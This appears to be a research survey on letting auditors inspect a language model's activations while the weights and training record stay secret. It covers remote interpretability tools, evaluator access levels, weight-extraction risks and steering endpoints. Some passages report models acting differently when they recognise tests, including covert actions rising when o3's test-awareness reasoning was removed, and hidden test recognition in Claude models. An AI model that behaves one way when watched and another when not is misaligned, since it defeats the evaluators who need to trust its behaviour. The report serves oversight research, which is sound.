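# Partial Model Privacy: Keeping Training Details and Weights Private While Exposing Inference

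## What a developer can hide and what it can show

Under partial model privacy, the developer of an AI model keeps secret how it trained the model and the weights, the numbers that training produced, but lets outsiders see how the model computes an answer. The models at issue are mostly large language models, which take in text and predict how it continues. Companies that sell access to the strongest ones usually show customers little besides the answer, because they want to protect an expensive product and because people could misuse a leaked model.

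Outside examiners would like to see more than a model's answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If the auditor sees only answers, they can collect conversations in which the chatbot didn't pander, but it might still do so in the next one. Access to the model's internal numbers would let the auditor test whether conservative users can be told apart from liberal ones using those numbers. If they can't, that is stronger evidence than the transcripts that the chatbot doesn't pander. The auditor can run this test without owning a copy of the model or knowing what went into it, which is the appeal of showing the computation and keeping the rest private.

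### From training data to an answer

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published every step of making Olmo 3, a family of language models. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the developers started with 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and picked a mix of about 6 trillion. They trained a model with 32 billion adjustable numbers on 5.5 trillion tokens, then on a smaller set chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, then on long documents. This produced a base model, which continues text but doesn't yet behave like an assistant. They trained it further with worked examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good solutions. They ran these later stages several times to compare settings.

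The training record consists of the data, the code, the settings, the logs, the reasons for preferring one data mix to another, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. After training, the developer runs only the weights, or parameters, which are much smaller than the record. These are the 32 billion numbers that were fixed when training stopped, and they determine what the model computes.

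Inference means running the trained model on an input. Each run produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which the machine normally discards after using them. The training record and the weights are stored files that a developer can keep private or publish. Activations don't exist until someone sends an input, so the developer can decide for each query how many to reveal.

Developers have long treated the training record and the weights as separate secrets. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on 100 indicators of openness. Meta, which had released Llama 2's weights, scored 100% for model access and 40% for data disclosure. On disclosure of the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power, companies that released weights averaged 53% and the others 9%. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report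 withheld details of the dataset, training method, hardware and model size.

A model's size is part of its architecture, the plan of how many layers it has and how they connect. Architecture doesn't fall clearly into what a developer can hide or what it can show. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography for AI, treats hiding the parameters and hiding the architecture as separate goals, and notes that many systems for proving a computation correct achieve only the first. Exposing inference makes architecture harder to hide. Anyone who receives a list of 768 numbers after each of twelve layers knows that the model is at least twelve layers deep and 768 numbers wide. A developer who wants to keep those facts secret has to show fewer layers or compress what it shows.

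### Inside one forward pass

Nearly all the work discussed here concerns transformers, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s, though Ai2's newest small models replace most of the attention layers described below with recurrent layers. Pythia 160M, for example, is a small research transformer with about 160 million weights. It has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 12 attention heads per layer, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

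The model first cuts the input into tokens and looks up each one in a table, which gives a vector of 768 numbers per token. This vector is the start of the residual stream. Each of the 12 transformer blocks reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the vector keeps its length all the way up while its contents change. A block has two parts:

- The attention layer moves information between tokens. In each head, every token's vector yields a query, a key and a value, three shorter vectors that come from multiplying it by learned matrices. The head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions.
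- The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It consists of simple units, or neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and bends the result with a fixed non-linear function.

If *x* is the residual stream at one point, the usual arrangement is

*x′* = *x* + Attention(norm(*x*))

*x″* = *x′* + FeedForward(norm(*x′*))

where "norm" rescales the vector to keep the numbers in a workable range. Details vary: Pythia computes the two parts side by side, and Olmo 3 applies the norm after each part instead of before it. None of that matters much for privacy.

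After the last block, one more matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 for Pythia). The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one. A chatbot user sees only the picked tokens.

The secret and the thing on display meet in the formula for a single neuron. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) writes it as

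*a*ⱼ = φ( Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ )

Here the *a*'s are activations, the *w*'s are weights, and φ is the non-linear function. The *w*'s stay the same for every input, while each new input gives new *a*'s on both sides of the equation, so someone who sees enough of them can solve for the weights. Pythia 160M produces 13 × 768, or 9,984, activation values per token, counting only the residual stream before the first block and after each of the twelve blocks. About 16,000 tokens of text, the length of a long short story, therefore yield as many activation values as the model has weights. A shortage of data won't protect the weights, though this count doesn't prove that anyone can recover them from these particular activations.

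A gradient measures how much an output would change if part of the input, an activation or a weight changed slightly. Training uses gradients to decide how to adjust the weights, and examiners use them to find which internal numbers an answer depended on. Computing gradients involves working backwards through the layers, which requires the weights. An outsider without the weights can get exact gradients only if the developer's machine computes and sends them.

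### Which combinations exist

Four combinations of secrecy and openness cover most of the practical cases.

| Arrangement | Training record | Weights | Activations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only service | secret | secret | secret | ChatGPT in a browser |
| Open weights, secret training | largely secret | public | anyone with the hardware can compute them | Qwen 3 32B |
| Fully open model | public | public | anyone with the hardware can compute them | Olmo 3, Olmicro |
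| Exposed inference | secret | secret | shown, in whole or in part | no public service known |

Ettinger and colleagues compare their model with Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 scores about as well as theirs or slightly better, but Alibaba never released its pretraining data or the base model it was made from. Qwen models remain popular, and Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its first month, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news page.

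Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is the newest fully open example. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints.

The last row of the table has no such example. In March 2026, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues wrote in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that they knew of no closed model whose provider offers access to its internal states. The closest public service is the American National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers inspect the internals of models running on remote machines. But it serves open-weight models, so it saves researchers from needing their own hardware and doesn't keep the weights private. Developers can also make private agreements with outside groups, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of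 embedded assessments* announced on-site work by four such groups.

### Words for degrees of access

Casper and colleagues adapted three terms from software testing for AI audits. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or next-token probabilities. White-box access covers all the internals, including weights, activations and gradients, and allows the auditor to fine-tune the model (train it further). They added "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer built and deployed the system, which includes most of the training record.

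They also coined "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but can't copy the parameters. This comes closest to exposed inference with hidden weights, but it also includes gradients and fine-tuning, which an interface that only displays activations doesn't offer. The term "grey-box" is too broad to be much use here, because it covers both an evaluator who sees a few token probabilities and one who sees every activation.

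The terminology isn't settled either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and training procedure as part of white-box access. It also places all access on one scale, where stronger access brings an auditor closer to rebuilding the system from scratch, resources aside. If that always held, partial privacy would offer little, because every gain in insight would reduce secrecy.

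Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, pull the scale apart. They separate model access (what an evaluator can do with the model) from model information (what the developer tells the evaluator about it), and treat the time allowed as a third matter. The distinction fits actual practice. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the testing organisation METR (2026) could query the model and read its raw written reasoning, and it separately received a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. Charnock and colleagues then bundle the parts into three access levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

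| Level | Model access | Information about training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | queries, checkpoints, raw reasoning, a version without harmlessness training, safety filters that can be switched off | topics included and excluded, intended behaviour | at least 20 business days |
| AL2 | fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | as AL1 | at least 20 business days |
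| AL3 | full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any objective, full access to filters | detailed contents and curation of the datasets | more than 20 business days |

Exposed inference with secret training combines the activations from AL3 with no more information than AL1 provides. Although Charnock and colleagues list a limited view of activations under grey-box access, AL2, their grey-box level, leaves them out. They say that a company needn't choose the same level in every column, and that one worried about disclosing information could offer deeper model access instead, which is very nearly the argument for partial privacy. They also warn that activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse-engineer, and they report that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

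### What counts as replication

"Replicating" a model can mean at least four things, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

In the plainest sense, extracting a model means obtaining its exact weights, as a thief would by copying the file. Someone who works from observed inputs and outputs may instead get different weights that compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a feed-forward layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the file but leaves every output the same. An observer can't tell the two files apart from their inputs and outputs, but either would be equally useful to a competitor.

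Imitating a model's behaviour produces a looser copy. The imitator trains another model, perhaps of a quite different design, to give similar answers. This new model may match the original on the inputs the imitator tried but differ on others.

Someone with the training recipe can also follow it again. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this would take about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That price leaves out most of the research that went into finding the recipe, which is a large part of what a secret training record protects. Repeating the training also doesn't reproduce the weights. Stanford researchers trained five copies of the small model GPT-2 on the same text, each from a different random starting point, and got five different sets of weights.

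Keeping the weights secret prevents simple copying, and keeping the training record secret makes the training harder to repeat. Neither prevents imitation, because even a service that shows only outputs gives an imitator answers to train on. A fair assessment of exposed inference therefore compares it with an output-only service and measures how much access to the activations helps someone copy the model, repeat its training, or imitate it.

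The arrangement is worth having only if it lets an examiner find what they need from the computation, without the weights or the training record, and still prevents replication in whichever of the four senses the developer cares about. Either goal is easy to meet alone, by publishing everything or by showing nothing, but meeting both is hard because an examiner and a copier would want many of the same numbers.

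## How outsiders can read and change a running model without holding its weights

An outsider can study a model's internals without having its weights if the machine that holds the weights runs the experiment. The researcher sends code to the machine, which runs it while the model is computing and sends back the results. The best-documented system of this kind, from Northeastern University in the United States, consists of NNsight, a Python library for writing such experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how both work.

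They built it mainly because academics lacked hardware. They surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models and found that 61% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored under 40% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, although much stronger open models existed. Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, which few university labs have.

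### From the researcher's code to the saved result

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model holds the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. A standard technique, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the answer changes. In pseudocode:

```
A = "The Colosseum is located in the city of"
B = "The Louvre is located in the city of"

on the remote model:
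    run A:  h = output of block 5 at the last token of "Colosseum"
    run B:  save before = most likely next token
    run B:  set output of block 5 at the last token of "Louvre" to h
            save after = most likely next token

compare before and after
```

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a version of this experiment for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in which the patch changes the answer about the Louvre from "Paris" to "Rome". One vector, taken partway through the model, was enough to move the museum to another city. In the 2024 design, the request goes through these steps:

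1. The researcher's computer loads a skeleton of the model. This contains the shape and number format of every layer, with placeholders where the weights would be.
2. The researcher writes Python code that refers to the skeleton's layers. NNsight doesn't execute these lines straight away. It records them as an *intervention graph*, a chart of the operations and the values that pass between them, and sends it to NDIF as a text file.
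3. NDIF puts the request in a queue for the chosen model, which is already in memory. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each of them receives the whole graph.
4. The server runs the model and interleaves the researcher's operations with the model's own. When it reaches block 5, it copies out the activation or puts in the new one, and then carries on from there.
5. The server sends back the values that the researcher marked with a save command.

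The model's computation is a graph with a set of values *V* and a set of operations *A*. An experiment adds values *V′* and operations *A′*. A "getter" is a link from *V* to *A′* that reads a value from the model, and a "setter" is a link from *V′* to *A* that writes a value into it. The combined graph can't contain a loop. For example, an experiment can't use a value from block 10 to change block 5 in the same run, because the value at block 10 already depends on block 5.

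In the patching example, the server returns only two tokens. The vector *h* never leaves the server, so the researcher reads one activation and overwrites another without seeing the values of either.

NNsight has since dropped the recorded graph. According to the 2026 guide to NNsight, the library now extracts the researcher's code and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model, pausing whenever the code needs an activation that the model hasn't computed yet. This lets researchers write ordinary "if" statements about real values. But the server now executes their Python instead of a list of known operations, which makes it harder for a developer to check for attempts to steal weights. NDIF's documentation from January 2026 has a section on a whitelist of Python modules, so NDIF apparently limits which modules the code can use.

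### What a private version would have to block

The models listed on NDIF's *Get Started* page, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, all have open weights. NDIF therefore shows that working remotely on a model's internals is practical, but not that weights can stay secret under such access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the approach for closed models without giving up their secrets.

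NDIF's users can read the model's parameters, which the project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists among the things a researcher can access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that users can't access the parameters directly and work with a copy instead, but the copy is there to stop one user from altering the model for everyone else. It doesn't keep the weights secret, because it contains the same values.

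NNsight's documentation for version 0.8.4, released in November 2026, shows how to apply a model's layers out of order. For instance, a user can feed a middle layer's activation into the output layer to see which word the model ranks highest at that point. The same feature lets a user recover the weights of any linear layer. If the layer computes *y* = *Wx* + *b*, an input of all zeros returns *b*, and an input with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere returns *b* plus column *i* of *W*. For a layer with 768 inputs, 769 such calls yield every weight. Overwriting the layer's input during a normal run and reading its output works just as well. A version of NNsight for private weights would have to remove out-of-order calls and several other features.

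NNsight can also show the arguments of individual operations inside a layer, including the weight matrix in a matrix multiplication. Another example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues trains a linear probe on the server to predict the output of layer 1 from the output of layer 0. If the model were private, anyone who downloaded that probe would have an approximate copy of layer 1. The server also returns, as log messages, anything the researcher's code prints, so if a developer limited only the saved values, data could still get out through the logs.

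The architecture and training details can also leak. The skeleton that NNsight loads in step 1 reveals the architecture before the researcher sends any requests. NDIF also offers to run checkpoints on demand, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, but a developer keeping its training record secret would probably want to offer only the finished model.

David Bau, one of NDIF's creators, considered closed models from the start. His *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024) proposed contracts that forbid extracting weights, neutral hosts that don't compete with the developer, and limits on how much data can leave the server. The data limits are feasible because experiments run on the server, so honest users download little. Bau argued that a host could set them so low that stealing a very large model would take the combined bandwidth of all users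 for many months or years. The limits protect the complete set of weights, but they offer much less protection for a single layer, which is far smaller, or against someone who only wants to imitate the model.

### Grades of permission

Charnock and colleagues put activations, gradients and logits together in their top access level. An interface can grant them separately, and they carry different risks:

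| Permission | What the outsider gets | What the developer newly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Text and reasoning traces | answers, and the reasoning the model writes before them | material for training an imitator |
| Logits | a score for every possible next token | clues to the model's width |
| Activations at chosen layers | vectors at points the developer picks | the width at those points, and some evidence about the layers between them |
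| All activations | the input and output of every layer | enough to solve for the weights of linear layers |
| Gradients | how strongly the output depends on each activation | information about the weights of all later layers |
| Write access | the ability to replace, add to or erase activations and see the effect | the model's response to internal states that no text would produce |
| The researcher's own code | any analysis or training, run next to the model | whatever the code can reach and send out |

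These permissions can't be strictly ranked from weakest to strongest. The patching experiment needs write access but returns no activations. Running a researcher's own code could reveal less than a full download of activations if the server returned only a few numbers per experiment, or far more if the code could open the weights file.

Write access is also hard to use well without read access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show that setting three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 reverses the meaning of the model's continuation of "The truth is the", for example from "truth" to "lie". The edit takes one line of code, but someone first had to find those three neurons among the thousands in that layer.

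Outsiders can also have write access to a model's text, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. The testing organisation Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on the model o3 and edited its reasoning partway through, which ordinary customers can't do. When Apollo removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026).

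### Raw activations and derived results

A developer can also send something computed from an activation instead of the activation itself. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property, reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to one score. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the vector as a short list of active features, each of which may have a label such as "legal language". A verbaliser is a model that describes the activation in words. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's use of probes and a verbaliser on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The results indicated that the model recognised tests without writing so at a rate of 6.5%, while it wrote that it recognised them at a rate of 0.8%. Outsiders can read these percentages without access to the activations.

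Outsiders do have to trust the instrument, though. If the developer trained a deception probe on crude lies, a low score is weak evidence about subtle ones, and an examiner who sees only the score can't tell. Examiners would be better off supplying their own probe for the server to apply, but this brings back some of the risk. A linear probe computes

*s* = *p* · *h*

where *h* is the activation, *p* is the direction the probe looks for, and *s* is the score (leaving out a constant). Each score is one linear equation in the unknown numbers of *h*. Someone who uploads 768 independent probes and applies them all to the same token can solve for a 768-number activation exactly. A server that accepts probes from outside therefore has to count them, or return something coarser than the exact score.

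Feature activations have a similar weakness. A sparse autoencoder approximates the activation as

*h* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *b* is a constant vector. If the developer publishes the directions and then shows the strengths for each token, outsiders can rebuild most of the activation. If it keeps the directions secret and shows only labels and strengths, they can't do so directly, but they also can't check whether the labels are right. Verbal descriptions are harder to turn back into numbers, and also harder to verify.

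### Steerable endpoints

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, published a joint proposal. Part of the proposal concerns a narrow kind of write access, which they call a *steerable endpoint* (an endpoint is an address that programs send requests to).

The idea starts from something developers already do in-house. A steering vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some property, such as the model's recognising that it is in a test. During inference the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one or more layers:

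*h′* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased when it suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's representations of being tested. If a company tests its own models this way, Apollo Research and AVERI want it to give outside evaluators an equivalent function.

They leave the technical details to later research. In the simplest version, the evaluator sends a prompt with a switch turned on, the developer's server applies the vector as the model runs, and the evaluator gets text back. The evaluator doesn't receive the weights or any activations, and doesn't need the vector. Beyond what an output-only service reveals, the developer exposes only the answers of a slightly altered model. This is one of the least revealing permissions in the table, provided that the developer chooses the vector.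 An evaluator who could upload any vector at any layer and read the logits would have general write access.

However, the evaluator must trust the developer's description of what the switch does. If the model behaves worse with the switch on, the vector may have weakened the model's belief that it is being tested, or it may simply have disrupted the model's thinking. An endpoint that also offered a random vector of the same length would help separate these explanations, because a random vector should disrupt the model without changing that belief. The evaluator would still need activations or probe scores to check that the developer's vector tracks the belief.

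### Sharing, speed and cost

Experiments can be faster to run remotely than locally, mainly because the remote model is already loaded. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran NNsight locally on a computer with four Nvidia H100 GPUs, loading Llama 3.1 8B took about 6 seconds, and activation patching on 32 examples took a third of a second. They also compared local and remote runs on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Local loading time grew almost in proportion to model size, while loading time on NDIF was negligible. Communication added a roughly constant delay to each remote experiment, and remote runs were faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

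They also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at plain text generation. NDIF was much faster at activation patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's machine, wait for the edit, and receive them back. NDIF makes the edit on the server and can also compute the final measurement there, such as the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". A developer with private weights would also want this arrangement because it sends fewer activations outside the developer's servers.

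Sharing a model slows experiments when many people want to use it. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, users take turns on a single copy, and running several experiments in one pass was still only planned. Researchers can wait less by bundling runs into a session, which queues only once. Large models add overhead because when an experiment reads or changes an activation spread over several GPUs, the server has to gather the pieces, run the operation, and split the result again. NNsight now also works with vLLM, a common engine for serving language models to many users, so a company might not need separate software for outside researchers.

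NDIF is free to use because the US National Science Foundation funds it. NDIF's *The Fabric* restricts the hardware to educational and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. A company would have to pay for the computing and find staff to run the safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues warn that people with the right experience may not have the time.

Letting outsiders run their own code may be the largest expense. Anthropic's researchers have long used an internal tool called Garçon to inspect and modify large models on a remote cluster, so the method already works on closed models for a company's own employees. But Garçon runs arbitrary code, which makes it unsafe for several people to share one running model, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that each user needs a separate copy. If a developer gave outside examiners the same freedom on a model of 530 billion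 parameters, each examiner would occupy another terabyte of GPU memory for as long as the work lasted.

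## Which interpretability methods work when the weights are hidden

Most of the common methods for studying a language model's internals don't require the researcher to hold the weights. They differ in which computations the developer has to run for the researcher. Several rely on tools that take more access to build than to use, so someone with the weights can build the tool once and others can then apply it through an interface that exposes much less.

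Michaelov and colleagues say that closed models, as companies sell them today, are not sufficient for studying internal mechanisms. They say open-weight models are sometimes sufficient, but some questions also require the training data or code. Exposed inference gives researchers a level of access between the two, and its usefulness depends on the method.

### Reading activations

The simplest instrument is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the difference between true and false statements. They collect the activation *h* at one layer for a set of labelled statements, and fit a direction *p* and a constant *c* so that

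P(true) = σ( *p* · *h* + *c* )

agrees with the labels as well as possible. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a model of width 768, this means fitting 769 numbers. The researcher could send the labelled statements to the developer's server, have it fit the probe there, and get back only the accuracy on statements that the probe hadn't seen. The method therefore needs read access on the server, but no activations have to leave it.

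Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. The comparison is apt because a thermometer detects a fever without explaining it. A probe can likewise detect information in a layer even if the model never uses it.

A probe also finds only what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It computes the strength of each feature from the activation:

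*f*ᵢ = φ( *e*ᵢ · *h* + *c*ᵢ )

It then adds up the feature directions *d*ᵢ in those strengths, as described earlier, to get *ĥ*, an approximation of *h*. In the basic design, the researcher trains all the directions and constants to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Training produces a dictionary of feature directions, but a person or another model has to label each one, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

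Training the autoencoder requires only read access to activations, but it uses a lot of data. At two bytes per number, a billion tokens of activations from one layer of Pythia 160M take up about 1.5 terabytes, nearly 5,000 times the size of the model's weights. If a developer limited how much data could leave its servers, as Bau proposed, it would have to train the autoencoder itself or run the outsider's training code.

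In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use a model's own neurons as detectors instead of training new ones. They chose neurons partly by the passages that activate them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An outsider could do the same with read access to the neurons. But if the developer also exposed the residual stream, the outsider would see both the inputs and outputs of each neuron's formula, which could help them work out the hidden weights.

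### Changing activations

Reading activations doesn't establish what they do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. As a simple case, suppose that the second number of an activation was 0 in every run that anyone watched. Then the two rules

*F* = 3*h*₁

*F* = 3*h*₁ + 100*h*₂

fit the observations equally well, but they disagree completely about what happens when someone sets *h*₂ to 1. Unless researchers can rule out such alternatives on other grounds, watching a model leaves the effect of an edit open whenever the edit points outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. The steering edits that Guo and colleagues studied lay almost entirely outside them. That is partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can't cover many directions.

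The gap was also large in practice. Guo and colleagues removed single features from models including GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and compared two ways of predicting whether the answer would become more or less likely. When the removal had any effect, linear probes predicted its direction correctly in 17–35% of cases, and gradients did so in 91–97%. Some of the probes' misses probably came from features that weren't active at the final token. These probes read only that token, so they predict no change when a feature is inactive there. Even so, an outsider with only read access shouldn't be confident about causes.

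Activation patching, the technique used in the Louvre experiment, tests causes directly. An example with invented numbers shows how researchers score the result. Let *F* be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", so *F* is positive when the model assigns "Rome" the higher probability.

| Run | Activation at the chosen place | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The Colosseum is located in the city of" | *h*ᴬ = (3, 1) | 7 |
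| B: "The Louvre is located in the city of" | *h*ᴮ = (1, 2) | −3 |
| B with the activation from A patched in | (3, 1) | 6 |

The two original runs are 10 points apart, and the patch moved *F* by 9 of them:

(6 − (−3)) / (7 − (−3)) = 0.9

This place therefore accounts for 90% of the difference in *F* between the prompts. If a patch elsewhere moved *F* by only 0.2, the researcher would conclude that little of the relevant information passes through there. The percentages for different places needn't add up to 100, because the same information can pass through several layers in turn. The researcher needs only the three values of *F* from the server.

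Steering also requires write access. Researchers often get the steering vector by subtraction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes how Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Its researchers took activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and subtracted activations on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user":

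*v* = mean(*h* on test prompts) − mean(*h* on user prompts)

An outsider could send the two sets of prompts and let the server compute and apply *v*, without ever receiving the vector.

Neurons can also be used for steering. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steer about as well as trained steering vectors. Each vector is a column of a weight matrix, so a developer who shared one would reveal part of the weights. The server can get the same effect without revealing the vector by increasing the neuron's activation.

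### Using gradients

Patching becomes slow when there are many places to test. Pythia 160M has 12 blocks, so a ten-token prompt gives 120 places to patch after a block. Testing each of the 768 numbers at each place separately takes 92,160 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one ordinary run of each prompt and one backward pass. It treats the model's response as a straight line near run B:

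*F*(*h*ᴬ) ≈ *F*(*h*ᴮ) + (*h*ᴬ − *h*ᴮ) · ∇*F*(*h*ᴮ)

Here ∇*F* is the gradient, with one entry for each number in the activation.

In the invented example, suppose that the layers above the patch compute

*F* = *h*₁² − *h*₂ − 2

in run B. This gives −3 before the patch and 6 after it, as in the table. The gradient at *h*ᴮ is (2, −1), and the difference between the two activations is also (2, −1), so their product is 5. Attribution patching therefore predicts that *F* will rise from −3 to 2, although real patching raises it to 6. It gets the direction right but underestimates the size, because the squared term grows faster than a straight line. Researchers usually use the method to draw up a shortlist and then patch the places on it for real.

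Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. Asked to continue "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by observed activations hardly changed this probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. A single backward pass predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this case afterwards as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of what is typical, but it shows what a researcher with only read access could miss.

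The developer's machine has to compute the gradients, and it can also multiply them by the activation differences and return one number per location. This reveals less than sending whole gradient vectors.

Some interpretability tools need gradients only while they are being built. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Building it requires averaging gradients over many token positions. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations into clusters, fits a separate average to each, and learns how much each cluster should count, which mostly means discarding clusters that give poor readouts. The result is one matrix per layer, and applying it requires only read access to the activations. A developer could build the lens and run it for outsiders, but should be cautious about publishing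 the matrices because they summarize what the later layers do on average.

### Natural language autoencoders

Building a natural language autoencoder requires extensive access to the model, but the finished tool can return only text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders built for several of Anthropic's Claude models. One module, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words. The other, the reconstructor, is used to rebuild the activation from those words alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must have carried most of the information in the activation.

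They build the pair as follows:

1. The verbaliser starts as a full copy of the target model. It gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the scaled activation in the place where a token's vector would normally go. It then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one under study. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.
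3. Plain copies do this badly. The verbaliser has never had a middle-layer activation as input, and it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to describe what a language model would be processing at the end of many text snippets. They trained both modules on pairs of activations and descriptions.
4. They then train the modules together, without any further descriptions. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes.

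If *z* is the explanation and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, the training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖². They report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² / average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the mean activation. A score of 0 means that the text is no better than guessing the mean every time, and a score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Step 3 usually gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so some of each activation never makes it into the text. The two modules could have developed a private code instead of readable explanations. But paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words does most of the work.

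An outsider without the weights can't follow this recipe, because both modules start as copies of the model being studied. Starting from a different model probably wouldn't work as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the activation passes through the verbaliser's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can process it, and that another model's weights couldn't. They saw autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of one model, though they didn't study this carefully. An outsider might therefore be able to use a close relative of the closed model, if the developer had released one. Otherwise the outsider would have to train an unrelated model to interpret the closed model's activations, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't try.

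The developer could instead run a finished autoencoder for outsiders. An evaluator would send a prompt and choose some tokens, and the server would run the model, pass the activations at those tokens to the verbaliser, and return the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, step 4 took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or about $1,150 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for Olmo 3. The largest models would cost far more. Using the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute. Explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical, so evaluators would have to choose their tokens carefully.

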